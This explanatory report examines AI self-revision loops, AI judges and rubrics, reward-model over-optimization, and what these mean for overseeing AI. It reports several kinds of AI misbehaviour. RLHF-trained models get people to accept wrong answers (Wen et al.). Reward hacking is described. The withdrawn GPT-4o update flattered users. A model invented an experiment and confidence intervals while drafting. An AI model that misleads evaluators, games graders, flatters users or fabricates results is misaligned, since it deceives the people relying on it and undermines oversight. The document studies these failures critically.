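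All five models in the main experiment got worse on the film ratings. Their average squared error rose by 5 to 29 percent, while the human participants' error fell by 18 percent. On the maths task, people improved from 83 to 88 percent correct and the models hardly changed. The newer GPT-5.2 did not improve on the maths task either, falling from 84.2 to 83.1 percent.

The human participants had more room to improve on the film ratings, since four of the five models had a smaller average error on their first attempt than people had on their second. The instructions also told participants to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which may have encouraged needless changes. When the researchers told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and did less damage, though they still did some.

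Tao and colleagues argue that rereading an answer without outside information can't reduce uncertainty about the right one. This seems too strong, since rereading can reveal a mistake that the reader, whether a person or a model, already had the information to spot. The result for film ratings is a reason to be cautious about repeated revision, but guessing a rating is a very different task from rewriting a memo. The agree-or-disagree problem is more relevant. By asking a model to "improve this memo", the manager implies that it needs changing, and a model that follows instructions will change it.

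### Letting the text stay as it is

SHL0MS (2026), in *Autoreason*, written with Hermes Agent, describes a loop that can reject every change. Each round works as follows:

1. A critic lists problems with the current text without suggesting fixes.
2. An author writes a new revision that addresses those problems.
3. A third model combines the current text and the revision into one version.
4. Three judges rank the unchanged text, the revision and the combined version, without knowing which is which.

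Each participant is a new session with no memory of earlier rounds. Each judge's ranking gives three points to the version in first place, two to second and one to third, a voting method called the Borda count. The version with the most points goes into the next round, and the unchanged text wins ties. The loop stops when the unchanged text wins twice in a row.

Suppose two of three judges rank the combined version first, the unchanged text second and the revision last. The third judge ranks the unchanged text first, the revision second and the combined version last.

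| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Combined version | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| New revision | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The tie rule keeps the unchanged text, even though two of the three judges preferred the combined version. If the revision had not been a candidate, the combined version would have won by two votes to one. The rule is deliberately cautious, and a candidate that no judge ranks first can affect the outcome.

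SHL0MS tested Autoreason on five open-ended business documents, such as a remote work policy, using Claude Sonnet 4. For comparison, the same model revised the same first drafts for 15 rounds with simpler instructions, such as "Improve this document." Seven AI judges ranked the final versions. Autoreason came first on three documents and averaged 27.8 points out of 35. A plain loop of critique and revision came first on the other two and averaged 22.4.

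The plain loops did much worse with Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker model. Over 15 rounds, three of its drafts shrank by 59 to 70 percent, one of them from 345 words to 102. On average, AI judges ranked the results of every plain loop below Haiku's unrevised first attempt. Autoreason's versions grew longer than the first attempts, and all seven judges ranked them first on all three tasks. The drafts that lost most of their content probably were worse, but a preference for length could explain part of Autoreason's perfect score.

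### What the stopping rule can show

In one run, SHL0MS let the loop continue after the unchanged text had won twice. Seven AI judges then preferred the version from round 15 to the one from round 25 by 6 to 1. Each new version had won its own round, so this is another case where a series of wins led to a text that judges liked less than an earlier draft. This is only one document, though, and seven judges choosing at random would split at least that unevenly about one time in eight.

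SHL0MS also ran the plain critique loop on that document for 90 rounds. AI judges gave the result 11 points out of 21, compared with 16 for the loop's version after 15 rounds and 15 for Autoreason's. The extra rounds made the document worse, but stopping the loop at 15 rounds worked about as well as Autoreason and took far less computing.

A loop can stop without having found a good text. If three judges ranked the versions at random, the unchanged text would win about 40 percent of rounds, partly because of the tie rule. It would win twice in a row after about nine rounds on average. In 15 repeat runs with Sonnet 4, the loop always stopped, after an average of 7.3 rounds.

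With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, the loop ran for 50 rounds on an open task without stopping. The unchanged text won only six rounds, far fewer than random judging would produce, so the judges had a real preference for the new versions. Yet when seven AI judges compared the final result with the results of four simpler loops, all seven ranked it last. SHL0MS then required a new version to win by at least two points. The loop stopped after 15 rounds, but its result still ranked below most of the simpler loops' results.

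Autoreason helped more when the task was more constrained. It ranked first when Sonnet 4.6 had to write a 500-word pitch from eight fixed facts, and it won two of three such tasks overall. The plain critique loop greatly exceeded the word limits. The manager's memo resembles these tasks because it has a few fixed facts and a length that suits busy directors.

Because AI judges may favour long texts, SHL0MS repeated one comparison with every final version cut to 1,465 words. Autoreason beat three of the simpler loops 7 to 0 but lost 6 to 1 to the loop instructed to make only minimal improvements. The test is imperfect because cutting a text can remove its ending, which penalizes longer documents, but it suggests that asking a model to change as little as possible is a serious alternative to an elaborate contest.

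Some of the apparent improvements may be false. One document began as a generic product launch plan. After 14 rounds it had details of customer research and specific figures, but the model had generated them and nobody had checked them. SHL0MS describes the document as more coherent and specific, not more factually accurate. When a model wrote an early draft of the Autoreason paper, it invented an experiment and some confidence intervals. A critic with access to the real data caught these errors in the first round.

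All the rankings of writing in the study come from AI judges, mostly Claude models judging other Claude models' work. SHL0MS has published shuffled, anonymous texts for human raters to score, but hasn't reported any human results. Until people have scored them, the study is better evidence about what AI judges prefer than about what makes a document good.

The programming tests in the same study don't have this weakness, because running a program shows whether it works. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Autoreason solved 75 percent of 150 problems when judged by tests the model could see while revising, compared with 71 percent for separate single attempts. On hidden tests, both solved 60 percent, so the advantage from revising did not carry over.

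In *LLM Review* (2026), models revise their creative writing after blind feedback from other models. An AI judge gave the writing five scores, most of which peaked after three rounds. Adding more models made all the scores worse. For writing by a small Llama model, average human ratings differed from the AI judge's by at most 0.018 points on a scale from 0 to 5. This agreement supports the general level of the scores, but people would have to rate drafts from different rounds to confirm that the third was the best place to stop.

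### How accurate the judge has to be

Even an unbiased judge can accept many harmful revisions. Suppose 30 percent of proposed revisions make a text better, 70 percent make it worse, and the judge is right about each kind 70 percent of the time. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts 21 of the 30 good ones and 21 of the 70 bad ones, so half of the revisions it accepts make the text worse.

If *h* is the share of proposals that help and *a* is the judge's accuracy, then

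harmful share of accepted revisions = (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*) ÷ [*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)]

The judge still helps, because accepting all 100 proposals would mean 70 harmful changes and 30 helpful ones. But if the good and bad changes it accepts are equally large, the text ends up no better than it started.

If three independent judges are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4 percent of the time. All three are right in 34.3 percent of cases (0.7³), and exactly two are right in 44.1 percent (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). Using the majority vote lowers the harmful share from 50 percent to about 39 percent. Copies of one model aren't independent, though. If the judges' errors are correlated at 0.21, the average that Hossain and colleagues found among ten AI judges, the harmful share is about 45 percent under a standard model of shared errors.

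Accepting a revision only when all three judges prefer it helps more. With independent judges, this would reduce the harmful share to about 16 percent. The loop would accept only 12 proposals in 100 and reject about two thirds of the good ones, but rejecting a good revision leaves the memo unchanged, while accepting a bad one can remove the cost estimate.

The formula also shows why a loop can help at first and later do harm. If good and bad changes are equally large, accepted revisions improve the text on average only when the judge's accuracy exceeds the share of harmful proposals. A rough first draft might have so many faults that 60 percent of proposals help, and a judge who is right 70 percent of the time is then good enough. Once the obvious faults are gone, perhaps only 10 percent of proposals help, and the same judge would accept nearly four harmful revisions for every helpful one.

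Since the manager can't tell when that point arrives, she should save every draft. If her readers prefer draft 3 to both draft 0 and draft 10, she can send draft 3.

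## What happened when models were trained or released on people's and graders' approval

If draft 10 is bad, the manager can go back to draft 3. An AI company that trains a model on unreliable verdicts has a bigger problem, because training changes the model, and everyone who uses the model may then get drafts with the same faults.

### How approval trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many texts, something scores them, and training makes the kinds of text that scored well more likely in future. People can't score enough texts for this. A company therefore usually collects a limited number of pairwise comparisons and uses them to train a reward model, which does the scoring. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained theirs to make this quantity as small as possible:

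loss = −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *r*₁ is the reward model's score for the text a person preferred, and *r*₂ is its score for the other text. The function σ converts the difference into the predicted probability of that preference. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives 73 percent. The loss is then 0.31 if the person preferred the text with the one-point lead, and 1.31 if they preferred the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with e^*r* as a text's strength, so it also assumes a single scale of quality.

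The researchers then trained the writing model to maximize

reward = *r* − β log(*p* ÷ *q*)

where *p* is the trained model's probability of writing the text and *q* is the original model's. If training makes a text 100 times more likely, the penalty is 4.6β. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, where its texts still resemble the ones that taught the reward model to score.

An AI judge with a rubric can replace the reward model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the criteria as a checklist, and argues that reward models trained on preferences tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. But rubrics are written in ordinary language, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that ambiguous wording affects training. If "clear" could mean either brief or fully explained, the model will learn whichever meaning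 the judge applies.

### Summaries that scored higher and got worse

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and found that training on human feedback helped. People preferred the summaries of a small model trained this way to reference summaries written by people 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the references, the figure was 43 percent.

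The researchers then tested how far they could push it. They trained a range of models against an earlier version of their reward model, some lightly and some much harder, and had paid labellers compare the results with the references. Light optimization improved the summaries. With harder optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions ran opposite to people's preferences. (Pan's essay loops later produced a similar split without any training.)

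Ordinary tests would not have given much warning. When someone had made a small edit to improve a summary, the larger of the two main reward models scored the edited version higher 82.8 percent of the time, almost as often as other people preferred it (84.1 percent). It also nearly always gave a lower score when someone had swapped the roles of the people in a summary. It was biased toward length, and when an improvement shortened the summary, it scored the improved version higher only 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for people. These figures come from a later version than the one that failed, so they don't show that length caused the failure. All of these tests used summaries that people had altered, and none used text from a model trained to score well with the reward model.

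The same study shows how a measure can lose its value as a model improves. ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, matched people's preferences in about 57 percent of comparisons between summaries by models trained only by imitation. For summaries by the model trained on feedback, it did so in about 50 percent, no better than chance.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training models on approval. They used reading questions and programming problems, which have right answers, and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training didn't make the models more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The researchers could detect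 this only because they knew the right answers; if the models had been writing memos, the higher approval would have looked like improvement.

Later work has made over-optimization easier to study. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a large "gold" reward model stood in for people, and smaller reward models learned from its preferences. The gold model could score every text, so the researchers could see when rising scores from the smaller models stopped meaning better output. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Combining several reward models also helps, though Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that this doesn't eliminate reward hacking. Experiments with a gold model may understate the difficulty because, unlike people, the model isn't affected by fatigue or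 flattery.

### Meta's attempt to fix the grader

In September 2026, researchers at Meta published a blog post called *Towards RL for Superhuman Text: Unslopping AI*. One of them, Jason Weston, announced on X that they had "solved the AI slop problem", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). The full technical report followed in October. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that standard reinforcement learning could already produce superb writing, and that the problem is graders that prefer slop.

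The researchers removed one section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. An AI judge then compared the two versions in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and judge, and the judge preferred the AI version in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of pairs, depending on the combination. When the researchers switched to ordinary rubrics, which a model wrote for each section, the AI version won every time.

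The percentages match 33 and 44 wins out of 52, the number of sections in the researchers' small test collection, so each has a margin of error of 10 to 13 points. The 52 sections came from 13 papers, which another AI model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, had rated as the best written of 400. Calling them "expert" therefore relies on an AI judge's opinion. (For fiction, the researchers used novels by winners of the Nobel and Pulitzer prizes, which is a better guarantee.)

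To fix the rubrics, the researchers revised the instructions for writing them:

1. A model follows the current instructions to write a rubric for each section.
2. A judge scores the human and AI versions on that rubric.
3. Another model, Kimi K2.6, sees the average scores and the cases where the human version did worst, and rewrites the instructions to widen the gap in the human version's favour.

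Kimi was instructed to do this "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". On five papers it never saw, the human versions started 4.2 points behind the AI versions on a ten-point scale, overtook them in the fourth round and led by 2.76 points in the fifth. Most of the change came from the AI versions' scores, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7 over the process, while the human versions' scores rose from 3.4 to 5.0.

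The early rubrics listed the claims and results that a section should mention. This favoured AI versions that summarized the whole paper in every section, and penalized human authors for leaving things out on purpose. The later rubrics rewarded selective writing. One set of instructions treated omission as a virtue and specified that an abstract should give only broad gains, not exact results. That may suit many computer science papers, but it would be bad advice for a clinical trial, where a doctor may read only the abstract and needs the numbers. A rubric like this could also reward the manager's AI system for dropping her cost estimate.

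### What the training achieved

The researchers used the new rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, a medium-sized model, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. The smaller model wrote 16 versions of each section, and training favoured the versions that scored above the group's average. To discourage padding, the rubric scores included a length factor, which was 1 near the target length and fell to 0 for sections 35 percent over it.

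After each round of training, the researchers developed a new rubric to find the faults that remained. GPT-5.6 then scored the writers on all three rubrics, on a scale that sets the human originals at 10:

| Writer | First rubric | Second rubric | Third rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
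| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

After one round of training, Qwen had overtaken the human experts on the first rubric, but it had become much worse on the second and hadn't improved on the third, so looking only at the first would have been misleading. A second round of training reversed the decline.

Meta ranks each writer by its lowest score, which puts the trained Qwen first with 9.6, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.4. But Qwen had trained on two of the three rubrics. On the third, it tied with Claude Opus 5.5, which is still impressive for a model of its size.

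The researchers also compared sections by the trained and untrained Qwen blind, using their own papers, and preferred the trained model 16 times to 2. For continuations of stories, they preferred it 19 times to 1. These margins are too large to be luck. However, the judges had designed the training, so they might have recognized its effects. The untrained Qwen was also a fairly weak writer, prone to similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". These 38 judgements show that the researchers thought training improved Qwen's writing, but not that people would prefer its sections to those of Claude Opus 5.5 or the original authors.

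On the story rubric, which this time was the one it had trained on, Qwen rose from 2.8 to 8.2. The best other model scored 6.8. Qwen's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the novelists, and it wrote about half as many paragraphs as they did. The researchers then added to the reward a simple program that compared 12 such features with the human text. Average sentence length fell to about 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the long sentences evidently hadn't lowered the score.

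The method worked poorly for Wikipedia articles. Qwen improved only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without any of this training. The researchers partly blame the judge they used in training, whose ratings showed a much smaller gap between human and AI articles than GPT-5.6's did. It may also have hurt that the model had to write each section with very little information about the subject. A medium-sized model may lack the facts it needs to write about an obscure topic, and a better writing rubric can't supply them.

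### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT model that users had seemed to like. The model, an update to GPT-4o released on 24 and 25 April, flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed these problems before release.

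OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but some were more concerned about its tone and style. Their testing didn't explicitly cover sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it either. The company relied on the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

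Over the two days after the release, user feedback and other signals made the problem clear. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't give the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 7 on the main signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 8. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 6.4 to 5.6. If it has 50 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.5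 to 5.5. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the main signal's weight is below two thirds, so a series of modest changes could reverse what the model learns.

Users could also judge only how an answer seemed at the time. If a chatbot encourages someone to quit their job, they may click thumbs-up that evening and regret quitting three months later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A larger A/B test of the same kind would have measured the same first impressions more precisely.

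OpenAI's account leaves out how often its testers feel that something is off about an update that turns out to be fine, so it doesn't show that companies should always trust expert testers over quantitative results. If the testers feel this about every update, their doubts carry little information. A reasonable response to such a warning is to delay the release and build a test for whatever bothers the testers. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.

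### The complaint about GPT-5.2's writing

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Users complained that it wrote worse than GPT-4.5, an earlier model that OpenAI had promoted partly for its writing. At a meeting with developers on 26 January 2026, someone asked the chief executive, Sam Altman, about feedback that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read". He replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*.

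Altman said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". By his account, the company gave writing too little attention rather than pushing too hard on a flawed measure of writing quality, which makes this case different from GPT-4o.

Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) describes how weeks of complaints exposed the problem. Complaints come from people annoyed enough to write, so they can't show how many users preferred the older model's prose, or for what purposes. Altman's admission makes a real decline likely, but neither report mentions a blind comparison of the two models, which would have been easy to run before the release. If the new model had failed coding tests that the old one passed, OpenAI would presumably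 have noticed much sooner.

### Why this matters for overseeing AI

Companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, and much of that work is as hard to score as a memo. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization. They are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but remain weaker there.

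Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the harder tasks METR gave models. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use for tasks where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a research direction.

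The Meta researchers saw something similar when they had Muse Spark 1.1 create tests for AI research agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on a test that Muse Spark 1.1 created alone, which leaves almost no room to tell strong systems apart, and 65.9 on one it created with detailed directions from a person. The 98 comes from a single run, so it is only a rough indication.

Oversight also requires designing tests and weighing arguments. Someone has to decide whether a proposed test would reveal dangerous behaviour, or whether a 40-page argument that a new model is safe is sound. If a company trains models to write such arguments and rewards the ones its reviewers approve, it may get better arguments, or it may get wrong answers that people are more likely to accept, as Wen and colleagues found. Reviewers who judge only by how convincing an argument seems can't tell which has happened.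 AI judges could read far more than reviewers, but the company would first have to find out whether those judges reward sound reasoning or polished writing.

### Can expert-aligned graders solve the problem?

The optimistic case is that Meta found a specific fault in graders and largely corrected it using existing text. Good writing is already plentiful, so nobody has to hire novelists to rate thousands of drafts. The rubrics also worked with GPT-5.6, a judge that wasn't used to develop them. The human sections led by 2.76 points with Muse Spark as the judge and by 1.65 with GPT-5.6. When training damaged the writing in a new way, the next rubric detected it, and more training repaired it. Li and colleagues expect stronger writers and judges to produce even better results.

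Sceptics can reply that the method only moves the problem. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), which itself uses rubrics to train models, says that its approach "moves the alignment problem partly into the judge", and that it is the wrong tool when the desired behaviour is truly holistic. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that open-ended writing has so many relevant criteria that checking them all is impractical, so assessments end up incomplete. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, propose removing the judge and letting the model, when shown the rubric, guide its own training. That would avoid a separate judge's biases, but any faults in the rubric would remain.

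A more serious doubt about Meta's version is whether its rubrics measure good writing or merely human writing. The process looks for any difference between human and model writing, and instructions to ignore superficial differences may not be enough. The researchers checked this by comparing GPT-5.6 with human papers of high, medium and low quality, which outscored it by 1.39, 0.95 and 0.37 points respectively. A measure of quality should produce that order, but even the low-quality papers scored higher than GPT-5.6. They may have been better written, or the rubrics may give some credit just for sounding human.

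Meta's procedure stops when it can no longer find a gap between the model and the experts. This could mean that the model writes as well as they do, or that the system revising the rubrics isn't good enough to find the remaining faults. When Muse Spark did the revising instead of Kimi K2.6 or Claude Opus 5, it struggled to find rubrics that favoured the experts at all. The procedure also can't show that a model's writing is "superhuman", the word used in the blog post's title, because it assumes the experts are better and would train a model that surpassed them to get worse.

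The evidence so far shows that graders can improve a lot where there are many examples that people broadly agree are good. It doesn't justify calling the problem "solved", and the manager has no such collection of memos to her twelve directors. Meta could settle much of the dispute by repeating the test that Stiennon and colleagues ran in 2020. It would train the model for much longer, have outside readers compare its sections with the human originals at several stages, and see whether they keep choosing the model's sections more often as its score rises.
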